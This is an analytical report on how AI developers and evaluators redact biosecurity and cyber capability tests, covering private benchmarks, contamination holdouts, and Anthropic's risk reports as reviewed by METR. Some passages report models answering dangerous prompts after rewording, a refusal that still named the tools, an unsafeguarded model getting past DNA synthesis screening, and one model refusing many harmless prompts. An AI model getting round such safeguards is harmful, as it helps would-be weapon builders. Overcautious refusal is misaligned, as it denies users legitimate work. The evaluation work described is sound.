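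SecureBio, which builds biological tests for AI models, published something close to an attestation in 2026. It tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and stated that it had access from April 2 to April 9, with one layer of biological filtering switched off. The model outscored the human experts on all of SecureBio's fixed question sets, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Readers can see that the testers had eight days and discount the findings accordingly. But SecureBio was reporting its own tests, whereas an attestation in STREAM's sense would vouch for material that OpenAI had withheld from its report.

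### What a missing example can reveal

If developers decide what to publish after seeing a result, their choice can reveal the result. Suppose that 10% of new models are above a biological threshold. Developers publish an example task in 90% of reports on models below it, but only 20% of reports on models above it. For 100 models, this gives the following counts.

| | Example published | Example missing | Total |
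|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Above the threshold | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| All models | 83 | 17 | 100 |

A reader who knows these rates and finds no example is looking at one of 17 reports, of which 8 concern a model above the threshold. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{above} \mid \text{missing}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.17} \approx 0.47$$

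The chance of a crossing rises from 10% to about 47% if the report omits an example, and falls from 10% to about 2.4% if it includes one.

Several omissions together can reveal more than a single omission. If developers also withheld the analysis methodology at the same rates, and made the two decisions independently, a report missing both items would have about an 88% chance of concerning a model above the threshold. The true figure would be lower because the decisions wouldn't be independent in practice. A nervous company would probably withhold both.

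These rates are invented, and nobody has enough reports to measure the real ones. In practice, a reader would compare a company's report with its earlier ones. If a company has included an example in every report for two years and then stops, readers will suspect that its model has crossed the threshold. They can infer nothing from a missing example if the company has never included one. The suspicion can also be unfair, since 9 of the 17 missing examples in the table come from developers with harmless models, who may only have wanted to keep their questions out of future training data.

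This matters mainly when a developer is trying to keep the result, or some detail of it, from attackers. It doesn't matter much if the developer announces the crossing anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra's ability in cyberattacks. The Forum allows developers to omit the sub-field of biology if the results are sensitive. But if reports usually specify virology and one refers only to biology, a reader can guess that the virology results were sensitive. Requiring more openness for claims of inability would make the problem worse, because it would widen the gap between reports on weak models and reports on strong ones.

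Developers can solve this by deciding what to publish before the test. If they published examples at the same rate above and below the threshold, a missing example would leave the chance that the model is above it at 10%. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes sharing tests privately and publishing a small, partly random selection, which a developer could choose before testing the model on any of the questions. A developer could also withhold a topic every time, whatever the score. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tasks for AI agents, omits the prompt for its task on evading screening. The omission reveals nothing about any model because it applies to all of them.

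The Forum's own text would support a fixed rule. It puts an asterisk on task examples, but its entry on high-level methods has no asterisk and already calls for one redacted question from every benchmark. STREAM requires the same. If companies followed that advice, only the amount of redaction would vary, and they could decide that in advance too.

A fixed rule can't cover everything, because no developer can decide how to describe a vulnerability before finding it. But a developer can promise to explain every gap in its report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting checklist, includes a question about whether every field is filled in and, if not, whether the report explains why. A developer could safely explain that it never publishes a particular item, but saying that the result was too sensitive would confirm what the reader suspected.

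### Telling governments earlier

Governments wouldn't have to draw such inferences if developers told them the results directly. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a proposal from the testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue that developers should share results long before a model crosses a threshold. They break each dangerous ability down into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills that the dangerous one requires. These skills form a gradient that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

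Under the proposal, a developer tells a government AI safety institute about each skill as soon as its tests detect it, before release. As the skills approach the red line, the information becomes more sensitive and fewer people are allowed to see it. The institute might mark early findings as controlled and classify later ones. Eventually it might talk only to company staff with security clearance, and give access only to those of its own staff who need to know.

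Pistillo and Stix prefer these institutes because they employ technical experts, don't compete with AI companies and mostly can't punish them, so companies should be more willing to admit problems. The European Union's AI Office does have enforcement powers, so they suggest a barrier there between the staff who receive the information and those who investigate. They also want institutes in different countries to warn each other, if necessary through "tearlines", sections of an intelligence report that leave out its sources and methods so that more people can read them.

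One advantage of having developers routinely report every early skill is that the existence of a confidential report doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that the same skills could serve as finer triggers in companies' own policies, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum begin by building agreement among developers.

The gradient suits scheming, the example Pistillo and Stix use, better than it suits weapons plots. A scheming model secretly pursues its own goals and has to supply every skill itself. In a weapons plot, people can supply whatever the model lacks. A model that can't plan an experiment might still be very useful to a team that can, so a missing precursor is weaker evidence of safety for weapons than for scheming.

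The proposal also does little for public accountability. Pistillo and Stix leave public disclosure outside its scope, and they count it as a benefit that classified information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An institute without enforcement powers could know that a model had crossed a threshold but be unable to make the developer respond. A tearline for the public that gave the type of skill, the date and the developer's response would answer some accountability questions without describing the tests.

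### How companies' reports measure up

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares company reports published before STREAM existed with that standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of that spring. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. Two of them usually scored each test separately, and all three then settled any differences, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They also invited the companies to object.

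Of the 23 criteria in the overall tally, 8 were fully met for some test in at least one report, 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met in any report. Individual tests scored lower than this combined tally, as the table shows. The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on long-form questions about biological risk |
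| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and left out human expert scores that were already public. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison somewhat favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of one test. Still, readers could not have told from the original chart that the model was near expert level.

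The format of a test could hide progress too. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. The test's developers later ran both models on their recommended version, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Stating the format and its likely effect on the scores would have warned readers without helping an attacker.

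The seven criteria that nobody met included example questions, full details of elicitation and the evidence that would have reversed the conclusion. Developers may have withheld the first two for security, to avoid contaminating training data or to avoid helping competitors. Reed and colleagues answer that developers can redact examples and use an attestation to cover elicitation. Security is a poor reason to omit the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole, which is hard to write down in advance, and propose that they publish a non-binding, indicative set of results.

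Stein-Perlman had made a blunter version of this complaint in June 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four biological tests and did well on the fourth. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI never explained why these scores put the model just below the threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests without saying what result would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic stated that its smaller model, Sonnet 4, was below the thresholds of concern. It gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant.

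One person replying to Stein-Perlman's post defends Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that the tests don't require the long-term memory and learning that real projects do. That may be right, but if so, Anthropic could have said it in a sentence and let readers debate it. Explaining why a score of 80% doesn't show a dangerous ability wouldn't require disclosing any pathogen, protocol or prompt, so the information hazard is close to nil. Without that explanation, it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

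Nobody seems to have scored the 2026 reports against STREAM. The closest equivalent is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, in which Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared that report with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results because these depended on internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar limits at OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about test questions that had leaked into training data, but noted that it had stopped giving some of those details. Their review covers the whole report, so it doesn't show whether the reporting of weapons tests has improved.

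Some recent reports do include details that were rare in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) identifies the public software that ran the model on its practical biology tasks and explains how the testers scored each set of questions. For one knowledge test, it gives the model's accuracy with and without the questions the model refused to answer. A model that refused half the questions and got the rest right would score 50% if the refused questions were counted and 100% if they weren't, and an attacker who got around the refusals would be using the model that scores 100%.

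## Tests whose questions are kept private

Developers have a good reason to leave out some of the example questions that McCaslin and colleagues ask for, because a realistic question about weapons may describe a hazardous procedure, and its answer key may be more hazardous still. The people who build these tests withhold some or all of the questions but publish a description of the test so that others can understand the scores.

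Li, Pan and colleagues published thousands of questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) after removing those that experts considered sensitive. In 2025 SecureBio described its Virology Capabilities Test in a public paper but kept the questions private. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, tests whether models refuse dangerous requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) lists each of the test's themes, but people must apply for the full set of prompts.

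| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,157 questions in the first version | 322 questions | 542 prompts |
| Subject | Knowledge close to what an attacker would need in biology, chemistry and computing | Practical problems in virology laboratories | Refusing dangerous biological requests and answering harmless ones |
| Public | The questions and the code | A description, expert scores and model scores | Every theme, nine sample prompts and model scores |
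| Private | 122 sensitive biology questions | The question set | The other prompts, open to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers on request |

### Stand-in questions

In early 2024, companies kept most of their weapons tests private. Li and colleagues created WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) so that any researcher could measure dangerous knowledge in a model and try to remove it. Academics and technical consultants worked out how a model might help with an attack, then wrote multiple-choice questions about what the attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000.

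The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one part of it. For the invented attack on a power grid, a stand-in question might cover how control equipment exchanges messages, but not how to exploit a flaw in a particular device. A model with no knowledge of how the equipment exchanges messages is unlikely to be much help in exploiting such a flaw.

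Li and colleagues immediately removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. The team also took legal advice on US export controls. They removed 122 biology questions. They add that nobody can safely list every hazardous area of biology in a public test, so the published questions probably cover the most dangerous areas least.

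Li and colleagues had developed a method of "unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of a subject. The method cut one model's score on the public biology questions from 76% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. But that model might have kept the more dangerous knowledge that the public questions only approximate, so the researchers used the 122 private questions to check. They conclude that models with lower scores on WMDP are also less capable of helping with malicious use. This supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, though outsiders cannot check the private result, and answering 122 questions is very different from helping with an attack.

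Researchers still use the public questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses them to test a newer unlearning method on two small models. The questions are less useful for comparing the strongest models, because an open model had already scored 76% in biology by 2024.

### A private test with a public description

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, it is one of the three most common publicly described biology tests. Many of its questions include images or rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work. Its questions are intended to have answers that nobody could look up. Expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%.

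Readers who can't see the questions can still work out much of what a model's score means from the experts' average of 22%. A model's score of 50% is a warning because it is more than double that average, though it would be reassuring if experts had averaged 95%.

SecureBio says the questions cover methods that people could misuse but exclude overtly hazardous material, so they too are partly stand-ins for more dangerous knowledge. A leak would probably damage the test more than it would harm public safety.

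Models now score well above the experts. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio posts its scores for models from nine companies on a public dashboard.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biological and chemical risk, though the company's framework sets no virology score for that level. Outsiders also can't check the virology test's answer key for mistakes because they don't have access to the questions, which is a good reason for an outside attestation.

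### Publishing the themes but not the prompts

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote BioTIER's prompts by hand, and each prompt's reviewers had to agree on it over three rounds. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when the user is a member of the public. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, which verified scientists should be able to ask about. A model should answer the other 144, which are harmless, although many are close to the boundary.

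For every theme, Marshall and colleagues publish a name, a short description and the number of prompts. They also label each prompt with the skill of the person likely to ask it, which is close to an actor class. Models should refuse six of the nine sample prompts. The samples are a small hazard because a question contains much less information than its answer, and they show readers how direct the requests are. The list of themes is more of an attention hazard because it shows which subjects specialists worry about most. Many of the pathogens are already on official control lists, which limits what the list adds.

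Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether a response contained what the user had asked for. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous prompts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also refused almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the dangerous prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* ranks second among 13 models. Eight Claude models in the larger comparison refused more than 90%, so the rank depends heavily on which models a developer includes.

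Two models with the same combined score can also differ in how dangerous they are. A model that refused every prompt about catastrophic harm and answered every one about dual-use research would score 63%, because 249 of the 398 prompts are about catastrophic harm. A model that refused 63% of each set would get the same score and be much more dangerous. SecureBio's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests gives a single figure for dangerous prompts. Publishing a separate score for each set would help readers a great deal while revealing very little to an attacker.

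Refusals are among the safeguards that developers promise when a model crosses a threshold, so BioTIER can help show whether developers kept that promise. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on July 2, weeks after their first tests. The score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at 95%. SecureBio now keeps a public tracker because a score from before release can't show a later fall.

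One redaction in the paper works particularly well. Marshall and colleagues label one theme CA-1 and don't say what it is. It accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four best models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Readers still learn that models share a serious gap, and can ask developers whether they have closed it. Only people who want to exploit or fix the gap need to know what the theme is, and those who want to fix it can ask SecureBio.

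The researchers name the models that refuse least. Naming them makes it slightly easier for an attacker to choose one, though anyone could find a permissive model by trying a few. It also puts pressure on their developers. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict refusals by a few closed models offer little security while capable, permissive open models are freely available.

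### Who decides what SecureBio redacts

SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it tests a model for a developer. They build on AEF-1, a standard it helped the AI Evaluator Forum write. The Forum is a network of independent evaluators. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to test the features in question, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on evaluators' access to models.

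SecureBio withholds material that is an information hazard or protected intellectual property. To identify information hazards, it checks whether the material falls within BioTIER's refusal set, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but has no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it must say whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

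The best feature of this rule is that BioTIER exists before the test begins, so a redaction reveals little about how the model scored. The duty to report a redaction's effect on the conclusions is also useful, because readers can then tell whether they are missing an illustration or part of the evidence.

The rule leaves SecureBio a lot of discretion. SecureBio wrote BioTIER and may apply it without consulting anyone, although it developed the list of risks with outside groups including RAND. Outsiders who know only the themes can't check a borderline decision, and they don't learn what a developer asked SecureBio to remove as confidential. SecureBio could, without exposing any secrets, publish how many such requests it received and how many it accepted.

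SecureBio's 2026 reports on OpenAI's models follow the rule in most respects that a reader can check. The report on GPT-5.5 quotes the model refusing a request and then naming suitable tools for it anyway, with square brackets in place of the request's purpose and the tools' names. Readers can still see that a refusal may contain the answer. The redactions almost certainly don't affect SecureBio's conclusions, but the report doesn't say so, which would have taken one sentence. The page of rules is more recent than this report, though AEF-1 itself dates from 2025.

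SecureBio also reported findings that OpenAI might have preferred to omit. Some of GPT-5.5's refusals weakened when testers reworded a request. In the later tests, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards found a way past some of the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. The public summary describes the method only as known and inconvenient in practice, and doesn't mention redactions. It also reports that OpenAI's safeguarded model answered about a third of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER. These passages show that SecureBio can publish unwelcome results, but not that it published all of them.

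### When test questions enter training data

Even a harmless test question may be worth keeping private. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include questions from public datasets, papers or online discussions along with their answers. Evaluators call this contamination.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), treats hazard and contamination as separate problems. It recommends that evaluators withhold hazardous datasets but explain how they made and checked the data, perhaps with invented examples. To limit contamination, it recommends keeping part of a test private, as a holdout set, even when its contents are safe. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on equally difficult held-out ones, the shared questions have probably leaked.

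The holdout set has to be large enough. Suppose a model gets 70% on 300 shared questions and 60% on 50 private ones. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{300} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.074$$

Chance alone could therefore easily produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is not good evidence of a leak. With 300 private questions, that limit falls to about 8 points, and a 10-point gap would be good evidence. Another reason for a large holdout set, given in ISED, is that developers can use the released questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators still disagree about how many questions to keep private.

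SecureBio keeps holdout sets that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on them with the models' other scores. It also puts canary strings, which are distinctive sequences of characters, in its files so that it can search for them online to check whether a file has leaked. It doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, forbids them to train on any part of its tests, and reports only overall scores so that they can't work on particular questions.

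Contamination distorts different tests in opposite directions. A model that has memorised virology answers looks more capable than it is, so its developer may apply unnecessary safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in BioTIER looks safer than it is, and may answer the same requests when they are reworded. A model that has unlearned only the facts in WMDP also looks safer than it is. Private questions therefore matter most for tests of safeguards. Marshall and colleagues accept that developers with access to BioTIER might train for it, and have kept a holdout set to detect this.

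### Published hacking tasks

Builders of cyberattack tests can often publish more than builders of biology tests. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and most users have installed the fix, a task based on that flaw is of little use to an attacker. Test builders can therefore publish tasks whose flaws have patches and withhold the rest. Biology has no equivalent, because a dangerous laboratory method still works ten years later.

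For the first version of WMDP, Li and colleagues did not have outside experts double-check the cyber questions, because reviewers were mainly concerned about biology and chemistry. Some of the cyber questions, though, ask about common hacking tools, and a few require very simple attack code.

Publishing a task based on a patched flaw still carries some risk. Owners of power grid control equipment may leave old software running for years, and the task could help someone attack it. Patched flaws also make weaker tests, because a model could succeed from memory if its training data included the fix or articles explaining it. A task based on a new flaw avoids this problem but is more dangerous to publish.

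Companies that test models on harder tasks tend to describe those tasks in general terms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* divides its tests into attacks with several stages and shorter tasks in areas such as network security. AI developers also help create some tests. OpenAI reports results on ExploitGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created with OpenAI and other AI companies. This cooperation may make a test more realistic, but it also makes private holdout tasks more important, since the companies could know the other tasks.

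### Whether a reader could rebuild what is missing

Withholding a detail is useful only if readers can't work it out, and a capable model could help them work it out. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking a strong model to fill in the missing parts of a redacted test description. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, has described a tension between being open about methods and preventing others from replicating dangerous capabilities, and says the question of what to share is unresolved.

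The closest evidence is ReproBAIT, a test in which a model must rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's versions recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. But a scientific paper is supposed to contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, whereas a redacted description deliberately omits that detail. The result therefore shows that withholding the finished software gives little protection when the full method is public, but not that a model could also recover a withheld method.

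In a smaller but more relevant test, evaluators gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim and asked it to propose experiments. According to SecureBio, its proposals largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. The model had apparently worked out from the aim what a competent scientist would do next. But this was one case, the experts who judged the match already knew the study, and the work was ordinary research.

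Models can also supply withheld material directly. In the BioTIER tests, the most permissive model gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Marshall and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the figure is an upper limit on how much help the model gave. If the answers are correct, keeping the same facts out of a test report achieves little, because anyone with that model can already get them.

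A capable model can also make a published detail more useful, because the model may be able to solve a problem only after someone gives it that detail. A publisher can find out whether this applies only by testing. An evaluator could privately give the draft description to a strong model without safeguards, then ask specialists whether the model recovered anything that mattered. ISED already advises evaluators to analyse, before they share findings about misuse, what readers could infer from them.

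### How far written information takes a novice

Someone can know a procedure without being able to carry it out. The best evidence on this is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues from February 2026, summarised by Marshall and colleagues. Novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. There was no statistically significant difference overall between the two groups, though there were signs that the models helped with some individual steps.

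Many people in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose 4 out of 100 people finish without a model and 7 out of 100 finish with one. The model might have raised the success rate by three-quarters, but a difference of three people could easily be luck, so a trial with so few successes can miss a real effect.

The failures suggest that many novices lacked skills that instructions couldn't supply, such as manual dexterity or the judgement to notice a mistake in time. If so, a novice would gain little from a leaked test question or a paragraph about methods. But the trial compared people with and without AI help, not with and without a particular document. The models used are also more than a year old, and newer ones score much higher on laboratory problems. Marshall and colleagues note that such trials are slow, expensive and ethically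 constrained, so evidence about current models may take a while.

Machines may replace some of the missing skill. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes an experiment in which an AI model directed a laboratory robot while a human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the chemicals and live photographs. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher says the team has also confirmed AI-written protocols in a laboratory. Neither case shows what a novice could do alone, because people with laboratory experience set up the work.

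After testing GPT-5.5, SecureBio judged that the model's high-level guidance probably has limited benefit for novices but could help experienced scientists find the obstacles in a project and decide what to try next. A published test design is also high-level guidance, so specialists, who need less help to use it, are the most likely to benefit. An evaluator who checks only whether a beginner could use the redacted text may therefore overlook the greater risk from specialists.

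## Anthropic's redacted risk reports and METR's reviews

In 2026 Anthropic began to publish risk reports, long documents that give its reasoning about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, with some passages removed. METR has read private versions of these reports and published reviews of them, which Anthropic has also had the right to redact. Together, the reports and reviews are the fullest attempt so far to publish the reasoning about a threshold while withholding the details.

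The first was Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), which covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and existing and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A second report followed in August.

### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic gives four reasons for redacting a risk report: to obey the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and people's privacy. The list is open-ended. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to explain each one briefly, though it warns that many explanations will be very general.

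A pilot report from the year before applied a stricter rule, removing text if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse or if it was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit" (Anthropic, 2025). The second condition required Anthropic to weigh its own interests against the public's. Anthropic now aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but it leaves the explicit weighing to outside reviewers, and not every report needs outside review.

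A full outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, leaving someone with only the public version unable to meaningfully judge whether to agree with the conclusions.

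That definition is good because it depends on what readers can still work out, not on how much text is missing. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decides on redactions. The Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, can also demand a review of any report. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had not done so for the August report and urged it to do so next time. Employees are another check, because Anthropic shares the unredacted reports with at least 200 of them, and they can object if they think the public version hides too much.

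In a full review, the reviewer reads a nearly unredacted version. Anthropic may hold back only what the law requires it to withhold or what it must keep confidential to protect its legal rights. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks for public comments on eight points within 30 days.

| About the report | About the redactions |
|---|---|
| Whether it contains enough information to assess the risks | Their general nature and scope |
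| How strong its reasoning is | Whether the reviewer accepts the stated reasons |
| Which key claims the reviewer disputes, and why | Whether they balance Anthropic's interests fairly against society's interest in transparency |
| How to reduce the risks further | Whether they matter to any of the reviewer's disagreements |

Such a reviewer does more than provide an attestation about withheld facts, because the reviewer also judges whether Anthropic should have withheld them.

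### The threshold for automated research

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests for this only in AI research, partly because it is easier to measure there and partly because the company thinks faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

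A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, a developer ordinarily uses three times as much computing power each year, and its methods become three times as efficient. "Effective compute", roughly the computing power that the old methods would have needed for the same result, therefore grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9² = 81 in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not double the rate of progress, because productivity is only one input.

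The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also double the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

This threshold has a number, a baseline and a rule about causes, so its evaluation design is more complete than that of either weapons threshold. Outsiders could apply it if they had Anthropic's measurements of its own progress. Those measurements are the sensitive part of this evaluation, as task specifics are in a weapons test. Publishing them might greatly help a rival company, though it wouldn't help a terrorist.

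### METR's review of the February report

In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". The section on this risk takes up about five of the report's hundred or so pages. Its central claim is that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, was far from able to automate such research. Anthropic supported this partly with a survey of its staff about how they used the model.

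In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

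METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of the model supported this conclusion, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected the company to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes.

Publishing the reasoning worked fairly well here. Anyone could see that a small survey was weak evidence for a claim about catastrophe, and METR could say so without disclosing anything secret. But a reader who sees only a summary of a survey can't catch an error like the miscounted answer.

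Withheld text mattered more in a separate review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model. For that review, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that were not in the public one.

### The August report in public and in private

Anthropic's second report came out on August 14 and covers the period to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code added to its production software, and that this had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. One reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, was that models scored so highly on Anthropic's best tests that the scores no longer distinguished one model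 from the next.

Anthropic was less sure about the factor of two in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the research speed-up implied by one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

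METR was right about this. If a company's best estimate is 1.95, and its uncertainty is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, there is about a 43% chance that the true figure is above two. The chance would be lower if the company suspected its estimate was too high, as Anthropic did, but still far from negligible. A reader who sees only "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably assume the chance is near zero.

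Anthropic could have published the private wording without helping anyone build a model. A rival would have learned that AI was making Anthropic's research almost twice as fast, but not how. The wording was public by November, and it seems to have done the company no harm. The redacted version withheld the technical detail and also part of the answer to an accountability question, whether a model had crossed the threshold.

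METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which appears to mean a doubling of progress. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning should trigger precautions before the danger is high.

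The difference between 1.97 and two is far too small to measure, but if Anthropic had concluded that its July models were over the threshold, the policy would have required a full outside review of any significantly redacted report on them. METR did read the private version, but through an arrangement that Anthropic was free to refuse.

METR had also done a lighter review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published it in October, without redactions, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

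### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day as its November review, METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mainly for analysing data.

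METR's evaluators saw training metrics, computing power figures, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had no access to the unreleased models and didn't ask to try them. It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Its main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast this score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

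| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The overall judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, and the team was not unanimous about it.

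Some of the most useful evidence is public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), notes that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the speed of progress. Scores for the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. Publishing those models' scores and dates reveals how capable they are, but not how Anthropic made them.

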